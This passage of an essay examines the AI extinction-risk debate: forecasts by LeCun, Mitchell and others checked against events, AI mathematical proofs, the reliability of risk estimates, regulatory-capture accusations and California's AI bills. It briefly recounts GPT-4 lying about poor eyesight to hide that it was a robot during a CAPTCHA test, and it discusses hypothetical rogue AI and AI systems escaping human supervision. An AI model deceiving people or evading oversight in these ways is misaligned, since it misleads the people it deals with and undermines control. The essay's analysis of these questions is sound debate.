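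In 2023 she applied this view to LLMs. She told Griffiths that babies learn by poking at the world to see what happens, and that much of what they learn never gets written down. LLMs learn passively from language, so she did not think they could have the kind of knowledge people have. She added that they had no agency and "don't want anything."

Mitchell made a good correction when she reported in her newsletter that a person had guided GPT-4 throughout the CAPTCHA test. But in OpenAI's own account, the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot, and it made up the excuse about poor eyesight. Her finding showed that the model lacked autonomy, but not that it was incapable of deceiving someone. Developers have since added much of that autonomy, and AI agents now browse the web and run programs without a person typing in each step.

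Ng disagrees with her about understanding. In a 2023 passage reprinted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), he wrote that no accepted scientific test for understanding exists, but that "to some extent" LLMs do understand the world. He was impressed by Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and altering this activity changed the moves it predicted. Training on moves alone had produced something like a board inside the model. Ng's calm about extinction therefore doesn't depend on believing that LLMs only imitate. In January 2026, partly to curb hype about AGI, he proposed a demanding test for it. To pass, a machine would have to spend several days learning and doing a job at a computer as well as a skilled professional.

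Mitchell's more recent objections are narrower. In 2025 she held a public discussion with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. She said that AI systems lacked metacognition (awareness of what they know and how sure they are) and episodic memory (memory of their own experiences). She also doubted that we could infer much from a machine passing a bar exam, because it may lack other abilities we would expect of a person who passed. One of her examples was ChatGPT's failure to draw a room without an elephant in it. By the time of the event, new image generators reportedly no longer had the problem, and she joked that she had to update her talk every three days.

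### The forecasts so far

Before the Munk Debate the speakers told Griffiths several things that can now be compared with events.

| Statement in June 2023 | Speaker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to keep a top AI system running for an hour without a crash | LeCun | No longer true |
| LLMs of the current type will disappear within five years | LeCun | Open until June 2028 |
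| AI will not soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in everything they do | Mitchell | True so far |
| Superhuman intelligence may be one or two years away | Tegmark, reporting what many people thought | Wrong |

LeCun's remark about crashes described the AI systems of the time, but he gave it as a reason why AI would not take over the world "anytime soon". That reason no longer holds, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

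His bet on LLMs has about eighteen months left and is going badly. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves described autoregressive models as the dominant design in February 2026, and the leading systems are still LLMs. LeCun expected their successors to reason and plan. Instead, developers trained LLMs to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and connected them to tools. He correctly identified the missing abilities, but seems to have been wrong that they required a different design.

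The most striking results have come from mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

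Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. The evening before he read the news, someone at dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, as he recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for decades, noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Experts can expect AI too soon, as Mitchell's history of broken promises shows, or too late, as they did with the Riemann proof.

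It is less clear how far the result carries over to other fields. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The pair also relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. The result reminded Marcus of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else.

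Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. Both he and Marcus trace the success to reliable checking, which also let the model succeed in the 1,000-step example above. They disagree about how much else can be checked that way. Researchers can quickly test whether a change to a training method lowers a model's error rate, but testing a new drug takes years. If most AI research can be tested quickly, Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue fails for AI research, the most important case.

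De Toffoli and Duede complain that AI proofs like this one give people no insight. That may be a fair criticism of the mathematics, but it is little reason to worry less about safety, because people will struggle to supervise a machine whose correct results they cannot follow.

None of these results involves the physical world, where LeCun's argument is strongest. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs do well at mathematics and programming, where sequences are predictable. But he said that no robot can do a task without training for it and that no car can drive itself everywhere, whereas a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Companies do run driverless taxis in some cities, but those cars can't drive themselves everywhere. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about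 human extinction*, that he is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

The clumsiness of robots would protect people only if a dangerous AI had to do its own physical work. Much of the economy already runs through computers, and a system with money or persuasive skill could get people to act for it.

### Doubts that do not depend on a distant date

Marcus had made a different argument two months before the Riemann proof. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he accepted that superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually. But he argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would have to kill every human, and he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would do so. He thought the people making these warnings underestimated humanity and knew little about how wars work. This is a serious objection to predictions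 of total extinction by a given year, but it is weaker against the broader definition at the Munk Debate, which also counted the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A machine could cause that by taking control and leaving most people alive.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the largest effects to take decades, as with electricity. They think people would keep control of AI as a tool during that time, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Slow adoption gives society time to deal with harms from widespread use, but it gives less protection against an accident inside a laboratory, which uses its newest models before anyone else does. They also say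 they are describing the median outcome, so a person can agree with them and still worry about the worst few percent.

### Who has to prove what

Byrnes argued that if Mitchell dismissed the danger because human-level AI was over thirty years away, she would need to be about 99 percent sure of that, which he thought was far more certainty than anyone could have. If the chance of its arrival is the same every year, keeping the total below 1 percent over thirty years requires a yearly chance under about 1 in 3,000. Byrnes doubted that LLMs would get there, but other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body, and thirty years earlier the neural networks behind today's AI had been an obscure part of the field. For the wait to be that long, all these approaches would have to fail, including AMI's. If LeCun is right about world models, his criticism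 of LLMs is no reason to expect a long wait, because he is trying to build the missing part himself.

Byrnes also did not think thirty years was too far ahead to matter. Governments plan for the climate of 2100, and people save for retirement over similar periods.

He also took Mitchell to be asking for a tested, quantitative model of how AI would cause extinction. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach Earth. They would have no validated model for estimating how likely the aliens were to wipe us out, but it would plainly be wrong to call the risk negligible. A sceptic can reply that everyone could see the ships, whereas people disagree about whether dangerous AI is approaching.

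Narayanan and Kapoor used aliens to make the opposite point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If they announced an 80 percent chance of an alien landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for evidence. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. They have neither for extinction from AI, so the numbers are guesses. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among expert forecasters. The high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the low end of the forecasters'.

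A forecaster's good track record does not help much either, because someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can still score very well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports anything below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. The two researchers concluded that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

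This is a good argument against treating 10 percent, or 0.38 percent, as a measurement. But it applies equally to LeCun's "negligible", which has no past cases, theory or track record behind it either. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that concrete evidence may arrive too late. Their demand for justification is strongest against costly bans and much weaker against paying for safety research, which restricts nobody's freedom. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority and to build resilience against catastrophes, and neither requires agreement on a date or a probability.

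## Whether talk of doom serves the AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor worried that governments would restrict people's freedom based on guesses. Ng and LeCun go further and say that some AI companies want such restrictions. They accuse these companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules for their own benefit, often against smaller rivals. Mitchell has also complained that frightening talk is good advertising and that it distracts people from harms such as disinformation and bias. Any of these charges could be true without the others. A company that uses fear to sell its products may want no regulation at all, and talk of extinction could distract lawmakers even if everyone were sincere.

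### The accusation and the replies

At the end of October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and change. They were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", he said, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). That December, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he warned of licences and reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind the big firms. He accepted that some people's worries were sincere, but pointed out that non-profits raise money to fight the dangers they describe and that individuals earn attention and speaking fees.

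In a post on X on 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He expected that if they succeeded, a few companies in the United States and China would control most of what people read and watch. He was gentler with his fellow scientists Hinton and Bengio, telling Hinton that the two were helping those companies "inadvertently".

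Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which hardly fitted a Big Tech conspiracy. In a CNBC interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. He said he worried about misinformation and misuse as well as loss of control, and did not want to start work on loss of control only "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

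Hinton's reply is stronger than Hassabis's because Hinton gave up a job to make it, while Hassabis would presumably have denied the charge whether or not it was true. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Someone who feared AI might well propose that, but it is also close to the licensing Ng had warned about.

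People at OpenAI have given the charge some support. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in 2023 that publishing very powerful AI would be unwise, but he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition (Fortune, 2023). Altman told Congress in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things".

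### How a safety rule can favour large firms

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork. A firm with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 percent of it to comply. A firm with revenue of $20 million spends half, and probably closes or sells itself. If the loss of small rivals raises the large firm's revenue by 1 percent, it takes in an extra $100 million, ten times what it spent. So a leading firm can have a good commercial reason to lobby for a rule that costs it money.

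The result changes if the rule exempts firms with revenue below, say, $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule now puts the leading companies at a slight disadvantage to startups. The burden is heaviest for a firm that has just become subject to it, which may be the leaders' most serious challenger.

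Ng approved of rules that are stricter for large organisations, as American workplace-safety law is. He objected to judging an AI model's danger by the computing power used to train it. He compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when a small motor can also run equipment in a bioweapons laboratory.

Makers of open-weight models may object even to a rule with a generous exemption. Once a company has published a model, it cannot switch off other people's copies or monitor their use, so requiring it to do either is in effect a ban on publishing. An exemption for startups also doesn't protect their suppliers. A firm with revenue of $20 million might build its product on a model that Meta gives away. If the rule persuades Meta to stop, the firm loses its supplier even though it has no compliance costs of its own.

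### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training and be able to shut their models down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the shutdown duty applied only to models a company directly controlled, which met one objection to regulating open-weight models. But Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill also covered modified versions on which someone else had spent at least $10 million.

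OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill, which they should have welcomed if they were spreading fear to obtain regulation. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, supported it, and that Anthropic gave it cautious support after some changes. Hinton and employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter, pointed out the irony that three giants were fighting a bill its opponents had called a Trojan horse for the giants.

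The opposition of three giant companies shows that not all of the industry wanted safety rules. Each company could still have been acting in self-interest, because a firm can praise regulation in general and still fight any bill it did not help to write. The bill's thresholds did not reassure small firms either. Local News Matters reported that more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill with Y Combinator, a company that funds startups.

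Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is close to Ng's point about motors. Exempting small developers answers the charge of capture, but it leaves a gap if a small model can do great harm. Newsom still took the risk seriously, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

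Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) appears to leave out a startup that only adapts someone else's large model, because the developer itself must have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

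Anthropic supported SB 53, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Legislators responded to objections by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

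Lobbying therefore made the law narrower and weaker, whereas a company trying to shut out small rivals would have wanted it to cover them. Anthropic may still have benefited. According to the law's text, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, so the law required little more of them and bound any large competitor that had been less careful.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord requires nothing of startups, so it doesn't make it harder for them to compete. Regulatory capture could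 still happen later if the six companies help write the standards and governments then impose them on everyone.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television.

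Nine days after Coxon's resignation, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had done before. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) reported that Coxon's post had reached 150 million views, but found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. Tech workers were soon writing joke resignations in the same format. The post would also have been strange publicity for Anthropic, since it accused the company of recklessness.

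Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the industry. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that AI leaders who said otherwise must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Huang said he did not know their motives, but suggested that they wanted relief from existing laws. Ng's theory is nearly the opposite, that they want more laws. Both theories could be true if a special licence for AI kept out newcomers and protected its holders from ordinary lawsuits, but Huang gave no example of a company asking for one. He did call safety concerns legitimate, and Nvidia joined the White House accord that month.

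In October LeCun called Dario Amodei "deluded". He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in AI laboratories suffered from paranoia. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. LeCun pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large funder linked to the movement. Constantin noted that Dario Amodei has denied being a follower.

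LeCun's new accusation that Amodei is deluded is hard to reconcile with his 2023 accusation that Amodei was using fear to capture the industry. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings. He could still lobby for rules that happen to suit him, but the warnings would not be a trick. Ball, who thinks the industry imposed the story of AI doom on the public, also suspected that its leaders had come to believe it.

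### Whether fear sells

Mitchell told Griffiths that it was "great marketing" for a company to say its AI was powerful enough to destroy humanity. She also offered the kinder explanation that people want their work to matter, and that some come to believe their own speculations too strongly. The marketing theory is easy to believe, because customers may assume that an AI capable of ending civilisation can also do routine office work.

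But in the same October interview, LeCun called the warnings bad marketing. If he is right, the companies are unlikely to be issuing them to sell more AI, unless they misjudge their own interests. He and Mitchell could both be right if talk of immense power attracts investors but puts off customers and voters. In that case, the talk would serve the companies only if the gains outweighed the losses.

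Anthropic's experience suggests that the losses can be large. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic's warnings gave both groups grounds to call it a hypocrite just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

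### Motives on both sides

The sceptics have commercial interests too. When LeCun attacked the heads of the rival laboratories, he worked for Meta, which gave its Llama models away. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta hoped to make Llama a standard, as Google did with Android, and earn money from services. It also argued that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open policy himself. His new company, AMI Labs, needs investors who doubt that LLMs are enough.

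Ng co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which offer AI courses, and runs AI Fund, which builds startups that benefit from free models. He told the senators that fear of extinction does harm, partly by discouraging students from entering the field. Huang would lose sales if AI development slowed.

Among those who warn of doom, the heads of AI companies have the most obvious interests, but Tegmark's institute depends on donations, and Bengio started LawZero with $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). Still, Hinton and Bengio made their names by building AI and could have earned far more by promoting it. Mitchell, an academic with no AI company to protect, has just as little to gain from doubting the danger.

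Motives affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. An executive who profits from fear would warn of the danger whether or not it was real, so the warning doesn't change the odds. A scientist who loses something by speaking out might be three times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not. That warning raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Similarly, a chip seller has reason to deny the danger whether or not it exists, so Huang's figure of 0 percent should change the listener's odds very little.

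Commercial interest bears on how far to trust what people say, not on whether an argument is sound. Russell's argument about the coffee robot is no better or worse because Altman and Amodei have said similar things. Commercial interest might explain why people voiced the fear so widely in 2023, but it doesn't explain where the fear came from, because the fear is older than the two men's companies. As Tegmark reminded Griffiths, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded.

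### Distraction from present harms

Even sincere warnings could do damage by taking up time lawmakers need for other problems. These include disinformation, bias and the economic disruption that Mitchell told Griffiths AI might cause. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, suspected that the companies welcomed the distraction, because people who worry about extinction pay less attention to copyright and lost jobs.

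Byrnes replied that by this logic every problem distracts from every other. Climate change would be a distraction from obesity, and someone working on nuclear disarmament would deserve criticism rather than thanks. The best answer to this objection is that attention and money are limited. Ng told the senators that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that worry about catastrophe might keep them from dealing with products that were already risky. Byrnes accepts that such trade-offs exist, since a person who gives everything to one charity has nothing left for another.

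Lawmakers can evidently work on both catastrophic and more immediate AI risks. In one small example, California's legislature spent much of 2024 arguing about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, yet Governor Newsom noted in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. The European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and loss of control in the same passage. Nobody knows, however, what else lawmakers might have done with the time they spent on catastrophic risks.

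If attention is scarce, someone has to rank the problems, and the rank of extinction depends on how likely it is. Ng gave the senators an illustrative estimate for the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at 0.1 percent, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at 1 percent, and the chance that it then gains the means to kill everyone at 1 percent. Multiplying them gives

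0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million.

With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction this century amounts to an average of 800 deaths, and a government would be foolish to neglect disinformation for that. At a chance of 1 percent, the average is 80 million. So the distraction charge is strong if Ng's estimate is roughly right, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

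Ng called his assumptions debatable, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts apply to his too. His weakest assumption may be the 1 percent chance that the other AI systems fail to act. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a fault that turns one model against people could be present in the others. If the other systems failed to act half the time, Ng's estimate would rise to 1 in 200,000.
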